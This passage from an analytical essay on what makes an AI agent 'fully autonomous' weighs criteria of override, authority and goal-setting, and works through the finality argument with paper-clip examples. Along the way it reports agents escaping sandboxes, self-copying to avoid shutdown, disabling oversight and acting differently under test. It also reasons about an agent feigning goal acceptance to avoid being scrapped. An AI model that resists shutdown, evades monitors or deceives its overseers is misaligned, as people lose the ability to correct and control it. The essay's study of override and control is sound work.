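- **An intervention that works.** The traveller presses the button after the first reservation, but it only closes the app on their phone, and the agent carries on running on the provider's server.

Even if each condition is met by somebody, there may be nobody who can stop the agent. The technician has the means and the traveller has the right, but they cannot reach each other. A large organization could have the same problem if its lawyers have the authority to stop an agent, its engineers control the switch and a third team receives the alerts.

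How soon a person can stop an agent can matter as much as whether they can stop it. If the agent books an €80 room every two minutes from 1 a.m. until the traveller wakes at 7 a.m., it will book 180 rooms for a total of €14,400. With a spending limit of €600, it could book only seven.

An automatic safeguard can act sooner. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes circuit breakers that suspend an agent's permissions when it spends unusually fast or departs from its declared behaviour. A circuit breaker that tripped after three reservations in ten minutes would limit the cost to €240. Whether this counts as human override is debatable, since a person chose the limit but everyone was asleep when the safeguard acted.

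Under the override criterion, an agent is fully autonomous only if no human is *able* to stop or correct it. Taken literally, this excludes the technician's case, because the technician is able to stop the agent but not allowed to. It probably also excludes the sleeping traveller's case, since people keep their abilities while asleep, as a pianist is still able to play the piano. Yet in both cases the agent books the rooms in Ohio. "Able" could instead be read as "able in time", but then any agent that works faster than people can react is beyond override while nobody is watching, and the criterion would also cover the invoice agent.

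The word "no" narrows the criterion further, because the traveller, the provider and the bank must all be unable to intervene.

### The right to direct and the power to stop

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026), who works at Wyrde AI, proposes a definition that depends entirely on who has authority over the agent. He starts from what he calls a mandate, a record of what the agent may do on a principal's behalf. The mandate covers the agent's goals, the scope and duration of its work, the risks it may take and any other constraints. The principal creates the mandate by authorizing the agent and can revoke it. In one of his examples, the principal asks an agent to take care of their travel, and the agent turns this request into an intention to book trips, a spending cap and a preference for punctuality.

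An agent is autonomous at a given time if no operative mandate exists (J = ∅, where J is the mandate at that time). Otherwise, it is delegated. The origin of the agent's goals doesn't matter, so an agent can be autonomous even if a human wrote its goals.

This definition avoids the problem with routine automation. The invoice agent may work alone all night, but it is delegated because the company has given it a mandate. Ferreira has a separate test for whether something is an agent at all, which includes weighing how much a situation matters. A thermostat has a very simple mandate, the temperature its owner sets, but it fails this test, so Ferreira calls it a delegated system rather than an agent.

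A driverless car counts as delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, and so does a coding agent that completes a task for a developer. Ferreira's example of an autonomous agent is one that learns a game by playing against itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, by contrast, rate Waymo's car as more autonomous than AlphaGo, which learned partly through self-play.

Ferreira's verdict on the game-playing agent is hard to reconcile with the rest of his account. He says that an owner who records goals for an agent and keeps the authority to revoke or override them is its principal. Researchers who train an agent to win at Go and could change its scoring system at any time seem to fit that description.

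Ferreira's definition is about retained authority, a person's standing right to direct an agent and to withdraw its permission to act. This differs from shutdown power, the practical ability to stop an agent from running, regardless of who has the right to direct it. One party may have both, but when a vendor operates an agent for a customer, the customer might have the right to withdraw the agent's permission to act for them while the vendor has the ability to shut it down.

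An autonomous agent in this sense has no principal, but Ferreira says that it still has an owner, who keeps it running and can switch it off. For example, an arts foundation might set up an agent to publish a poem every day, sign away any right to tell it what to write, and continue to pay for its server. Nobody would have authority over the poems, but the foundation could stop them at any time. The agent would be autonomous by Ferreira's definition but not by the override criterion.

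Ferreira wants every agent, autonomous or delegated, to have an identifiable owner who can shut it down through a mechanism the agent cannot bypass. The mechanism has to be outside the AI model, so that stopping the agent never depends on the agent itself. He notes that this may be the only direct control left over an autonomous agent.

An agent can also escape the control of people who still have full authority over it. When an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment in July 2026, the company presumably still had full authority over it. Under Ferreira's definition, it was a delegated agent that exceeded its authority. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but a ban on autonomous agents in Ferreira's sense would not have covered this case, which is one of the clearest examples of what Mitchell and colleagues fear.

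If the traveller withdraws the booking agent's permission and the agent keeps running, it no longer has a mandate from anyone, so the definition, taken literally, now classifies it as autonomous. That description is quite apt, because an agent that acts with nobody's permission is alarming. But it means that, as with the code criterion, an agent's status can change while its software stays the same.

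It may also be hard to tell whether an owner has really given up authority. The arts foundation still controls the server and could rewrite the agent's instructions. Its promise not to do so matters only if a contract, a law or the foundation's conscience holds it to that promise, and examining the agent would not show whether any of these does.

### Unstoppable autonomous agents

Allen and colleagues define "unstoppable autonomous agents" as "autonomous agents that cannot be shut down", which comes much closer to the override criterion. A cryptocurrency wallet, social media accounts and other tools are optional for such an agent. Allen and colleagues wrote their survey for the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), an academic consortium that studies blockchains, and first published it in June 2026.

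Allen and colleagues reject some companies' claim that an agent becomes autonomous once it can earn and spend its own money. They separate three ideas that these companies confuse. Automation means the agent can make transactions without waiting for human approval. Intelligence autonomy means it acts on its own perception and learning instead of strictly following rules written in advance. Execution autonomy means it can withstand tampering, censorship and attempts to shut it down.

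A wallet provides only automation, because the agent can pay for things without asking but whoever runs its server can still turn the server off. Conversely, a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, may be very hard to stop even though it only follows fixed rules. An unstoppable autonomous agent would have both intelligence autonomy and execution autonomy. Allen and colleagues think today's AI agents already have a substantial degree of the first but not necessarily the second.

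An agent with automation can act without human involvement, but only one with execution autonomy could act beyond human override. Much of the confusion about wallets comes from treating a lack of human involvement as evidence that humans can't override the agent.

Allen and colleagues describe two ways an unstoppable agent could arise. Somebody could deploy one specifically to persist, perhaps with malicious intent, or an agent built to provide an ordinary service could escape its sandbox and copy itself. They present this as a developing risk. In the research they cite, models had copied themselves on the same machine but could not yet complete the whole process on outside computers, so there may have been no such agents when they defined the category.

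The definition doesn't say who must be unable to shut the agent down, or for how long. Allen and colleagues then ask what technical and institutional mechanisms could reliably detect and shut down unstoppable agents when no single party has the authority or ability to intervene. They seem to use "unstoppable" for an agent that nobody can stop with the arrangements that exist at the time, because their question would make no sense if nobody could ever stop it. If so, better cooperation between companies or governments could make the same agent stoppable.

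Their question also overlaps with much of what the four conditions of override cover. A network with no central operator may have no one with the authority or the means to intervene. In an ordinary service, the operator can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a fraudulent payment. Blockchain transactions are final by design, so stopping the agent would not recover money it had already sent.

Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Allen and colleagues point out that financial regulators usually look for an operator, and that it is unclear whom they would pursue if no human directs an agent's transactions. Ferreira holds the owner responsible when there is no principal. But Ferreira defines the owner as someone who can suspend the agent or shut it down, so an unstoppable agent would have no owner in that sense.

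### Finding out before it is too late

The override criterion describes what many people fear about full autonomy better than the involvement criterion does, but it is very hard to apply before an intervention fails. If the traveller stops the booking agent, that shows only that one person could stop it on that occasion. Even a failed attempt doesn't show that nobody can stop the agent, because the provider and the bank have yet to try.

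To prove that an agent is beyond human override, people would have to try every way of stopping it and fail. A call not to develop the agent would then be far too late. Until then, a developer can say that someone could surely stop it, even if nobody has ever tested its off switch.

One remedy is to treat an agent as beyond override until its developer has shown otherwise. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose something similar for their levels of involvement. A developer would give an independent body evidence that an agent operates at or below a certain level. The body would test the agent and issue a certificate, which the developer would have to renew after changing the agent's tools, model or environment.

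A certificate for override could require a drill covering all four conditions. The testers would start the agent on a realistic task, make something go wrong without warning the people on duty, and measure how long they took to notice. The testers would check that someone on duty was allowed to use the switch and knew where it was, and look for anything that kept running after the switch was used. For an agent that drives a car or runs a chemical plant, they would also have to check that stopping it halfway was safe.

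This would make the criterion usable in advance, but it would cover many more agents. The invoice agent would count as beyond override just because nobody had held a drill for it. A company could reasonably reserve drills for agents that can cause serious harm, but then the harm would again matter at least as much as the definition of autonomy. A drill may also reveal little about an agent that behaves differently when tested, so passing one would be good evidence, but not a guarantee, that the agent can be overridden.

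The override criterion works best against a developer who deliberately builds an agent with no way to stop it, because the fault is visible in the design and a ban on development can specifically forbid it. It works much less well when a developer installs an off switch in good faith and later finds that it doesn't work. Research on reliable override systems, which Mitchell and colleagues also ask for, would probably help more in that case than a ban.

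## Agents that set their own goals

The goal criterion is whether an agent sets or changes its own goals. This is separate from whether anyone can stop it, since an agent that nobody can stop may still be doing exactly what its owner asked. Adewumi and colleagues consider an AI fully autonomous when it develops its own objectives and lacks responsible human oversight.

### Objectives and oversight

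The part of the definition about objectives comes from engineering. *High autonomy systems* (Zeigler, 1990) reviewed ways of combining AI with control theory, the study of how to keep machines such as engines and aircraft behaving as intended. It also gave benchmarks for levels of autonomy. As Adewumi and colleagues describe them, a level 1 system achieves objectives someone has set for it, a level 2 system adapts to changes in its environment, and a level 3 system develops its own objectives.

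Suppose an AI agent runs a family's heating and lights and orders their groceries. At level 1, it heats the living room to 21°C because the family chose that temperature. At level 2, it notices that the family has started coming home later and delays the heating. At level 3, it might decide that the family should waste less food, and then start planning their meals accordingly.

Adewumi and colleagues prefer this scale to a six-level one for vehicles because it allows for a system that develops its own objectives. A car can reach the highest level of the vehicle scale without choosing its own destination.

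The paper doesn't always keep to its definition, so it's hard to tell whether an AI must both be at level 3 and lack responsible oversight to count as fully autonomous. For example, the paper calls oversight "essential for fully autonomous AI" and recommends it for a fully autonomous AI that can change its goal. But by the paper's definition, an AI with responsible oversight isn't fully autonomous. In these passages, the phrase seems to mean any system at level 3, supervised or not. If that were the definition, the paper's title would rule out systems that the paper accepts.

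Lack of oversight alone is too broad a test, since it covers even very limited systems. A test based on the ability to develop objectives is also too broad, because it would forbid a household assistant that suggests cutting food waste and waits for the family to agree.

Most of their case rests on the lack of oversight, though. Their arguments about job losses, social bias and blind trust also apply to systems that never choose a goal. Goals matter more in their argument about "selfish coordination", where an AI pursues its own ends while dealing with others. It might, for instance, allocate itself as much energy as possible.

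Still, an agent that sets its own goals is harder to oversee. Anyone with a thermometer can check whether the assistant is keeping to the temperature the family chose. But if the assistant itself chose to cut food waste, someone has to judge whether that was a sensible aim as well as whether the assistant is achieving it. This is a good reason to supervise such systems more closely, as Adewumi and colleagues recommend.

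### Working alone and choosing a purpose

The two halves of the definition correspond roughly to two senses of "autonomy". Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, observes that engineers usually use the word to mean the ability to operate without human guidance. Machines could once do this only in controlled surroundings, such as an assembly line where every part arrives in the expected place. A self-driving car has to choose suitable actions on ordinary roads, but somebody has still set the goal those actions are judged by, which is to drive safely and efficiently from one place to another.

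*Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, a paper in this engineering tradition, cites Talos, the bronze giant of Greek myth that walked round Crete three times a day and threw boulders at approaching enemy ships. Talos needed no guidance, but Zeus had given it the task of protecting the island.

Philosophers usually mean more by autonomy than working without help. Immanuel Kant described it as the capacity to "give oneself the law", and Totschnig takes this to mean deciding for oneself what one's goal or principle of action will be, for example to pursue knowledge or justice. An agent with a predetermined and unchangeable goal would not be autonomous in this sense, however little help it needed. Totschnig calls this stronger capacity "full autonomy" and argues, against the predominant view, that an AI could have it.

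Kant's own standard is stricter still, because the law an agent gives itself must be a universal moral principle and not just something the agent happens to want. A household assistant that started collecting teaspoons unprompted would have chosen its own goal, but it would not be autonomous in Kant's sense. Chiodo, of the Politecnico di Milano, asks how people came to describe vehicles with the word Kant chose for something essentially human.

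Some agents fall between a machine with a fixed purpose and a Kantian moral agent. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) distinguish between self-driven, authentic and self-governing agents. Their example of a self-driven system is a laboratory in which an AI forms hypotheses, has robots test them and uses the results to form new ones. It can run for a long time without human feedback, but people have still prescribed what it does. An authentic agent's behaviour reflects what it has itself experienced and learned, as when a cat comes to like pushing things off tables. A self-governing agent makes its own rules, which they think requires some form of consciousness.

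To decide whether a system is fully autonomous, Adewumi and colleagues ask only whether it can develop objectives. Requiring consciousness would make a call not to build such systems very difficult to apply, since there is no agreed test for consciousness in machines.

### Boden's three aspects of self-control

In *Autonomy*, a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, Wheeler tries to explain what a machine would need to be autonomous, without treating autonomy as a mystery. He starts from an analysis by the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who divides an agent's control over itself into three aspects.

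The first is how much experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct the agent's behaviour. Two household assistants that start out identical might respond differently to the same cold evening because one has learned from a family that likes open windows and the other from a family that doesn't.

The second is how far those mechanisms are self-generated instead of imposed by a designer. Boden is referring to order that emerges from simple parts, not to learning. In a computer simulation by Craig Reynolds, each virtual bird followed three rules: don't get too close to the birds around you, don't get too far away, and move at roughly their speed. The birds formed a flock that stayed together while passing obstacles, although no rule described a flock. Wheeler points out that self-organization isn't enough for autonomy, because some chemical reactions show it too.

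The third is how far the agent can reflect on its own mechanisms and change them selectively. For example, if the assistant has a rule to order milk whenever the carton is half empty, it might notice that the family keeps pouring sour milk away and revise the rule.

Boden treats these as matters of degree. Wheeler pictures them as three axes of an "autonomy space", in which an agent is more autonomous the higher it scores on each. A graded definition is probably more accurate than a yes-or-no one, but less useful for a prohibition, because someone would still have to decide where to set the limit.

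An assistant could also score well on all three while its goal stayed the same. It could learn the family's habits, develop its own routines and rewrite its rule about milk, all to keep the kitchen stocked. Wheeler therefore thinks the analysis is incomplete. He wants to know what kind of autonomy would make people take seriously the fear of a superintelligent machine whose self-generated goals diverge radically from those of humans. He argues that an agent with that kind of autonomy must be able to arrive at its own life-plan and modify it in the light of experience and evidence.

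This raises the questions of what would make a life-plan the agent's *own* and whether planning a life requires consciousness. Wheeler suggests the more manageable question of whether an AI could add new beliefs, desires and values to the set that governs its behaviour. He cites neuroscientific work suggesting that brains do this through Bayesian inference, a method of updating probabilities as evidence arrives, which AI systems have long used. This is encouraging for beliefs, since the assistant could learn from a record of the family's thermostat adjustments that they prefer 19°C, but it is much less obvious how such a record could give the assistant a preference of its own.

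### From subgoals to a new final goal

An agent can "develop its own objectives" in a very ordinary way or a very radical one. The household assistant could do any of the following, from the weakest sense to the strongest:

- It chooses subgoals. The family asks for dinner for six on Saturday, and the assistant decides to check the fridge, order fish and have the oven hot by seven.
- It interprets a vague instruction. The family asks it to get the house ready for Grandma, and it takes this to mean a warmer spare room and a light left on in the hall.
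- It starts tasks under a standing instruction. In January the family told it to keep the kitchen stocked, and in March it orders rice without anyone mentioning rice.
- It adds a goal. It begins to keep a record of the birds that pass the doorbell camera, which nobody requested and which does nothing for the household, while still doing all its other work.
- It replaces its final goal. It now cares only about the birds, and leaves the house dark and cold because more of them come to the windows that way.

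The first sense is too weak to define full autonomy, because almost any agent that plans would qualify. *Deterministic Autonomous Systems* (Covrigaru and Lindsay, 1991) argues this using SOAR, a computer architecture that generates its own subgoals. The paper denies that this makes SOAR autonomous. Each subgoal depends on the goal above it, so the system never independently chooses what to pursue. A chess program has the same limitation, because it can only play chess.

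Under Covrigaru and Lindsay's own proposal, an autonomous agent needs several independent top-level goals and the ability to choose between them, but the goals don't have to be new. They argue that someone who chooses between watching television and going to the cinema makes an autonomous decision, even if both goals existed beforehand. By this standard, the household assistant could meet the condition about goals just by deciding whether to deal with the heating or the shopping first. The proposal was meant to explain why a dog seems autonomous and a chess computer doesn't, and it may do that well, but it would be far too broad as a basis for a ban.

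Acquiring a new goal isn't enough to make a system autonomous. The UNIX operating system acquires one whenever a user starts a program, and hardly anyone would call it autonomous. The goal has to come from within the system. This requirement excludes some agents that people have good reason to fear. If a hacker makes a family's household assistant unlock the front door for burglars, the assistant's goal has changed completely, but the hacker chose the new one. Adewumi and colleagues suggest that a compromised AI is arguably not autonomous, because of the outside influence.

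Adding a goal is also easy to confuse with replacing the final one. *Autonomy*, a chapter by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe on the design of software agents, defines autonomy as the ability to generate one's own goals, and holds that these come from underlying motivations. Greed, for example, doesn't specify anything to be achieved, but it can lead to the goal of robbing a bank. If a developer gave the household assistant a motivation of thrift, the assistant could decide to find a cheaper electricity supplier, and later to get the loft insulated. It would have set itself two new goals while keeping the motivation it was given.

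Such an assistant is autonomous in Luck and colleagues' strict sense because it can generate its own goals, an ability an agent either has or lacks. By Totschnig's standard, it isn't fully autonomous if its thrift can never change. Thrift works much like a final goal here, so the agent can keep producing new goals indefinitely without changing what it ultimately pursues.

Agents in 2026 routinely do the first three things on the list. Coding agents choose subgoals and interpret vague requests such as "tidy this up", and OpenClaw starts tasks by itself. Whether OpenClaw also adds goals depends on how broadly one interprets its owner's wishes. If it saw in the owner's inbox that their passport was about to expire and began filling in a renewal form, it would probably be doing something the owner wanted, even though the owner had never mentioned passports.

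The evidence that agents replace their final goals is much weaker. Adewumi and colleagues say that tests published in 2024 found leading models modifying their goals. But in the same tests, models tried to disable oversight, which suggests they were holding on to the goals they were given rather than replacing them. Adewumi and colleagues also mention models that tried to copy themselves elsewhere to avoid being shut down. Avoiding shutdown could have been a subgoal, since an agent can rarely finish a task once it is switched off. The OpenAI agent that escaped from its testing environment in July 2026 may also have been trying to do well in the test.

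### What supporters of full autonomy want

Adewumi and colleagues name Liu and colleagues as advocates of fully autonomous AI, but the two groups disagree less than this suggests. In *AI Autonomy* (2022), Liu, Mazumder and colleagues want agents that learn on their own initiative after deployment and adapt to unexpected circumstances without engineers having to retrain them.

The main example is a robot that greets hotel guests. When it sees a face, it calculates how much the face differs from each one it knows. If the smallest difference reaches a set threshold, it treats the person as new. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the face differs from those of three known guests by 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. The smallest difference is 0.7, so the robot asks for the guest's name, takes some pictures and learns to recognize the guest, without needing an engineer to start the process.

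The robot has created a new task for itself, but only to help it do the job it already had. Liu and colleagues include a component that checks whether something new is relevant to that job. For example, if a person has no luggage and so is probably not a guest, the robot doesn't learn the face. Their proposal doesn't call for a robot that replaces its final goal, which might stop learning about guests and study something unrelated to them.

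They also describe a working system, which is closer to the household assistant. It controls lights through typed commands and starts with phrases such as "switch off the light in" followed by a room. If a user types "turn off the light in the kitchen", the system doesn't recognize the wording, so it asks whether the user wants to switch the light off, switch it on or change its colour. Once the user has chosen and confirmed the details, it stores the new phrase so that anyone can use it later. A user takes part each time the system learns a phrase, so "fully autonomous" here means independent of engineers, not of people in general.

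The systems Liu and colleagues describe interpret unclear instructions and start learning tasks under a standing instruction, which is closer to choosing subgoals than to setting a new final goal. Because these systems adapt to change, they would be at Zeigler's level 2, unless a learning task counts as an objective of its own. Liu and colleagues can therefore support "fully autonomous" AI without supporting what Adewumi and colleagues oppose.

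Learning after deployment still carries risks, because tests done before a system's release may no longer reflect how it behaves a month later, and users can teach it mistakes. Liu and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar black patch on the road could ask the passenger what to do, or follow the car in front if that car gets through safely, but either source could be wrong. They say it would be very dangerous for a car to learn by trial and error while driving, and they include a component for assessing risk. But an agent can learn something dangerous while its goal remains acceptable, so the goal criterion is a poor guide to this problem.

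### A new goal or a new reading of the old one

Suppose the family has asked the household assistant to keep the house comfortable. It keeps the living room at 21°C for two winters, then lets the temperature fall to 18°C in the third. Different causes could produce this same drop. The assistant may have read that cooler rooms are healthier and now count 18°C as comfortable, which would be a new interpretation of the same goal. It may have acquired the goal of saving money. Or its sensor may be faulty and read three degrees too high, in which case neither the goal nor the assistant's interpretation of it has changed.

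Even with a formal definition, whether the assistant has set a new goal depends on how somebody chose to describe the original one. Covrigaru and Lindsay define a goal as a pair made up of the current state and the set of final states that would achieve the goal. Two goals are equivalent if their sets of final states are identical. As they note, this leaves out goals of *staying* in a desirable state, such as keeping a house comfortable, but one can compare the sets of desirable states in the same way. If the set consists of temperatures, adding 18°C to it produces a new goal. If it consists of "comfortable states", the set is the same as before and the assistant has only changed its mind about what belongs in it.

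The family could look for a situation where the explanations predict different behaviour. If they installed solar panels that made heating free, an assistant that wanted to save money would have no reason to keep the room cool, but one that considered 18°C comfortable would keep it at that temperature. They could also complain of the cold. An assistant that had misread their wishes should then turn the heating up, but one that wanted to save money might do the same if it expected the family to otherwise replace it with a more generous assistant.

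Asking the assistant for its reasons may not help much either. Adewumi and colleagues cite 2025 research finding that the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes out can omit parts of how it reached its answer. Covrigaru and Lindsay go further, calling autonomy "in the eye of the beholder" because people attribute goals to a system based on its behavior. That may be too pessimistic for a system like SOAR, which keeps a record of its goals that programmers can read. A language model has no such record, and although programmers can read its instructions, training also shapes how it responds to them.

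This leaves developers a lot of room to avoid a ban based on the goal criterion. If an assistant was told to "keep the living room at 21°C", almost any departure looks like a new goal. If it was told to "look after the family", it could lower the heating, cancel the newspaper and choose the children's school, and the developer could describe each decision as an interpretation of the instruction. The broader instruction gives the assistant far more freedom but makes it much harder to show that it has set its own goal.

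## Whether an artificial agent could change the goal it was given

Some of the people most worried about advanced AI think a rational agent would never replace its final goal. If they are right, no rational agent will be fully autonomous in the strongest sense of the goal criterion, and a ban on such agents would not apply to anything. Totschnig, who disagrees, calls their reasoning the finality argument.

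### The finality argument

The argument is about an agent that has a definite final goal and chooses its actions by how well they serve it. Theorists usually represent the goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent isn't sure what an action will lead to, it multiplies each possible outcome's number by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The total is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest total.

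The argument then has four steps:

1. The agent judges every action by its current final goal.
2. Replacing that goal would also be an action, so the agent judges it in the same way.
3. With a different goal, the agent would work on something else, which makes success at the current goal less likely.
4. The agent therefore keeps its current goal.

Totschnig also gives a shorter version, in which the agent could justify changing its final goal only by appealing to a higher goal, and by definition there isn't one.

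The earliest source he cites for the argument is *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls this tendency "goal-content integrity" and applies it only to final goals, because an intelligent agent would change its subgoals all the time.

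*Preference stability*, an article on the LessWrong forum, gives a human example. Suppose someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. The pill would work, but he would refuse it because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it. Likewise, an agent with full access to its own code may be able to rewrite its goal, and the claim is only that it would have no reason to.

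### A choice scored in paper clips

Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make paper clips. A much simpler machine is enough to show the calculation.

Suppose an agent runs a small factory for a year and values only the number of paper clips it makes. There is a 90% chance that the machines run normally and produce 1,000,000 paper clips, and a 10% chance that a breakdown limits the total to 200,000. If the agent keeps its goal, the expected total is 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 200,000 = 920,000 paper clips.

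It could instead rewrite its goal so that it values only staples. It would then finish the 10,000 paper clips already on the production line and make staples for the rest of the year. If a staple takes as long to make as a paper clip, the two options compare as follows:

| Choice | Expected paper clips | Expected staples |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paper-clip goal | 920,000 | 0 |
| Replace it with the staple goal | 10,000 | 910,000 |

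The agent keeps its goal because 920,000 is more than 10,000. It doesn't count the staples because it doesn't value them when it makes the decision. Based on the same table, an agent that started with the staple goal would keep that goal, by 910,000 to 0.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves a result of this kind for a mathematically defined agent. That agent modifies itself only if the change strictly increases expected value by its current standard, because a change that brings no improvement isn't worth the effort. This condition matters when two options tie. Suppose the factory agent could add a second goal of recording the birds outside, which it would pursue only when the machines had run out of wire. It would expect to make 920,000 paper clips with or without the second goal, so its current goal gives it no reason to reject the addition. The finality argument is therefore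 much weaker against an agent adding a harmless goal than against one replacing the goal it has.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, dispute even the main case. They argue that abandoning a goal doesn't make an agent irrational about means and ends, because that kind of rationality only requires an agent to pursue the goals it currently has. But the factory agent chooses before the change, while it still values paper clips, and the change would mean 910,000 fewer of them. The timing problem may show that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal, but it gives no reason to expect that an agent designed to choose whatever yields the most paper clips over the year would abandon that goal. An agent that counted only the next hour's paper clips, by contrast, would have no reason to care which goal it had tomorrow.

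### Changes an agent would choose

Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. One is that other people may have preferences about what those goals are. Suppose the factory's owner also wants staples, and is 80% likely to scrap the agent before it starts work unless it adopts a new goal of making equal numbers of paper clips and staples. Keeping the old goal yields 0.2 × 920,000 = 184,000 expected paper clips, while adopting the new one yields 460,000. The agent should therefore accept the new goal, as it should whenever the chance of being scrapped is above 50%.

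Pretending to accept would be better still, producing 920,000 paper clips if nobody noticed. So it matters whether others can see an agent's goals. Bostrom suggests that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so they would trust it enough to make deals.

An agent might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Or it might delete part of its utility function to save memory, if that part was large and would almost certainly never affect a decision. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) credits Carl Shulman with a more ominous case, in which an agent could deter attackers by giving itself a desire for retribution and letting them see it. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a system that has become very poor might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products.

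These cases refute the shorter version of the finality argument, because the agent's current goal already justifies the change and no higher goal is needed. They also make Bostrom a poor source for the claim that full autonomy is impossible, because he thinks agents generally have a reason to protect their final goals but that other reasons can outweigh it.

It is less clear that the factory agent sets its own goal when it gives in to the owner. It chooses to accept the new goal, but it does so under threat and on terms the owner wrote.

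### What counts as a paper clip

The finality argument treats an agent's goal as separate from its beliefs, so the agent could learn any amount about the world and keep the same goal. The first of Totschnig's two main objections is that an agent has to understand its goal in terms of what it knows about the world, so the meaning of the goal can change as the agent learns.

He takes an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, in which the paper-clip machine is powerful enough to turn the whole world into paper clips. Once it has used up all the paper, and all the people who might want to clip it, the objects it makes may no longer count as paper clips. If the machine decides that a paper clip has to be usable, it will stop long before then.

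A developer could try to avoid the question by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes. Petersen thinks this might work, but Totschnig doesn't, because technical terms depend on scientific theories. A metre is the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, so a goal stated in metres relies on current ideas about light and time. If those ideas turned out to be confused, the agent would have to reinterpret the goal or give it up as meaningless.

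Scientists have dropped such terms before. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. If one of them had left instructions to keep the kitchen free of phlogiston, a household assistant could reply that there is no such thing, or it could take the instruction to be about smoke and install an extractor fan. Totschnig compares the difficulty of interpreting such an instruction to the long debate over how to interpret a political constitution.

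A supporter of the finality argument can answer that the wording of the goal never changes. Totschnig replies that the wording gives people little control, because nobody can predict how a superhuman AI would come to understand it. He concludes that an agent that decides what its goal means is, for practical purposes, choosing the goal.

This is a good reason not to rely on a carefully worded goal. But an unpredictable interpretation isn't necessarily an autonomous one. If a pupil counting the fish in a picture learns that whales are mammals and crosses them off, she has corrected a mistake without choosing a new purpose. An agent that wonders whether a useless paper clip is still a paper clip may likewise be trying to find out what its goal requires. Full autonomy in Totschnig's sense seems to depend more on whether an agent could know what its goal requires and still decide to pursue something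 else.

### Judging a goal to be groundless

The second objection, which Totschnig considers incontrovertible, is about such a decision. He argues that a general intelligence would understand what goals are and know that a goal has force only if a value or principle supports it. People make paper clips to hold papers together and so keep their records in order. An agent that looked for the value behind "make as many paper clips as possible" and found none would regard the goal as irrelevant and adopt one it considered valid.

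However, an agent can understand a justification without acting on it. A historian who doesn't fast can still explain why medieval monks thought they should. Even agreeing with a justification may not be enough, since many people are convinced they should exercise but don't.

Bostrom supports the general point with David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate action without some desire. He adds that the point doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

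Suppose someone asks the factory agent whether paper clips are worth making, and it writes an excellent essay concluding that they are not. It could then go back to comparing 920,000 with 10,000. The essay would not change the result, because the agent chooses only by expected paper clips. The essay could matter only if the agent gave some weight to whether its goals are justified. But if its developers had built it that way, paper clips would never have been the only thing that guided it.

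Totschnig could reply that such a machine doesn't really understand what a goal is, and so isn't a general intelligence. That would make his argument true by definition, but people would still face a machine that could outplan them and would keep making paper clips. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends, because he wants to know what powerful systems would do, whether or not a philosopher would call them fully rational.

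Totschnig also says that values have been thought to come from four main sources: the objective world, reason, evolution or the subjective will. On each of these views, Totschnig argues, a general AI should be expected to change its original goal. This is especially hard to accept for the last view, because if values come from an agent's own will, an agent that already wants to make paper clips could keep making them.

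In a response to the article on a research ethics blog, Segerdahl (2022) suggests that people throughout the debate treat it as their task to project the right human self-image onto future AI, and asks whether that task is meaningful. His doubt is relevant to the second objection, which assumes that a general AI would treat its goals much as a reflective person does.

The objection still supports Totschnig's more modest claim that nobody can rule out a fully autonomous AI, since someone might build an agent whose judgements about justification change what it pursues. But his conclusion that the fear of a paper-clip AI is unfounded doesn't follow, because developers don't have to build agents that way.

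### Mistakes and shortcuts

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020), a commentary on Totschnig's article, rejects the finality argument for more practical reasons. Dennis, a computer scientist, points out that an agent predicts the effects of its actions with a model of the world, and that a perfect model would have to be as complex as the world itself. An agent may therefore take an action that changes its utility function without expecting it to. For instance, the factory agent might install an update to speed up its machines, and a bug in the update might make the agent count staples as paper clips.

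An agent could take this risk knowingly. Suppose the update raises expected production by 10%, to 1,012,000 paper clips, but has a 5% chance of turning the agent into a staple-maker that produces only 10,000 paper clips. The expected total is 0.95 × 1,012,000 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 961,900, more than the 920,000 it can expect without the update. An agent that cares only about paper clips should install it. If it were offered twenty updates in a row, each with the same risk and percentage gain, it should install them all, although the chance of its goal surviving would be only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

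Dennis also doubts that real agents would always seek the action with the highest expected utility. An agent with limited time may settle for one that is good enough. Suppose the factory agent accepts the first plan it expects to produce at least 400,000 paper clips, and the owner suggests, without any threat, that it adopt the goal of making equal numbers of paper clips and staples. If the agent considers this plan first, it will accept, because it expects the plan to produce 460,000 paper clips, and it will never work out that keeping its goal would have produced twice as many.

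An accidental change probably doesn't make an agent autonomous in the philosophical sense. A person whose character changes after a head injury hasn't decided to live by new principles. But the agent has changed its own goal, as the goal criterion requires, and the factory's owner has the same problem whether or not the change was deliberate.

Dennis also argues that an agent with a fixed final goal can still be fully autonomous. She imagines an agent that always seeks the good of humanity but adopts and drops lesser goals. It might make paper clips until it judged that there were enough, then switch to something more useful. She thinks many people would call this agent fully autonomous.

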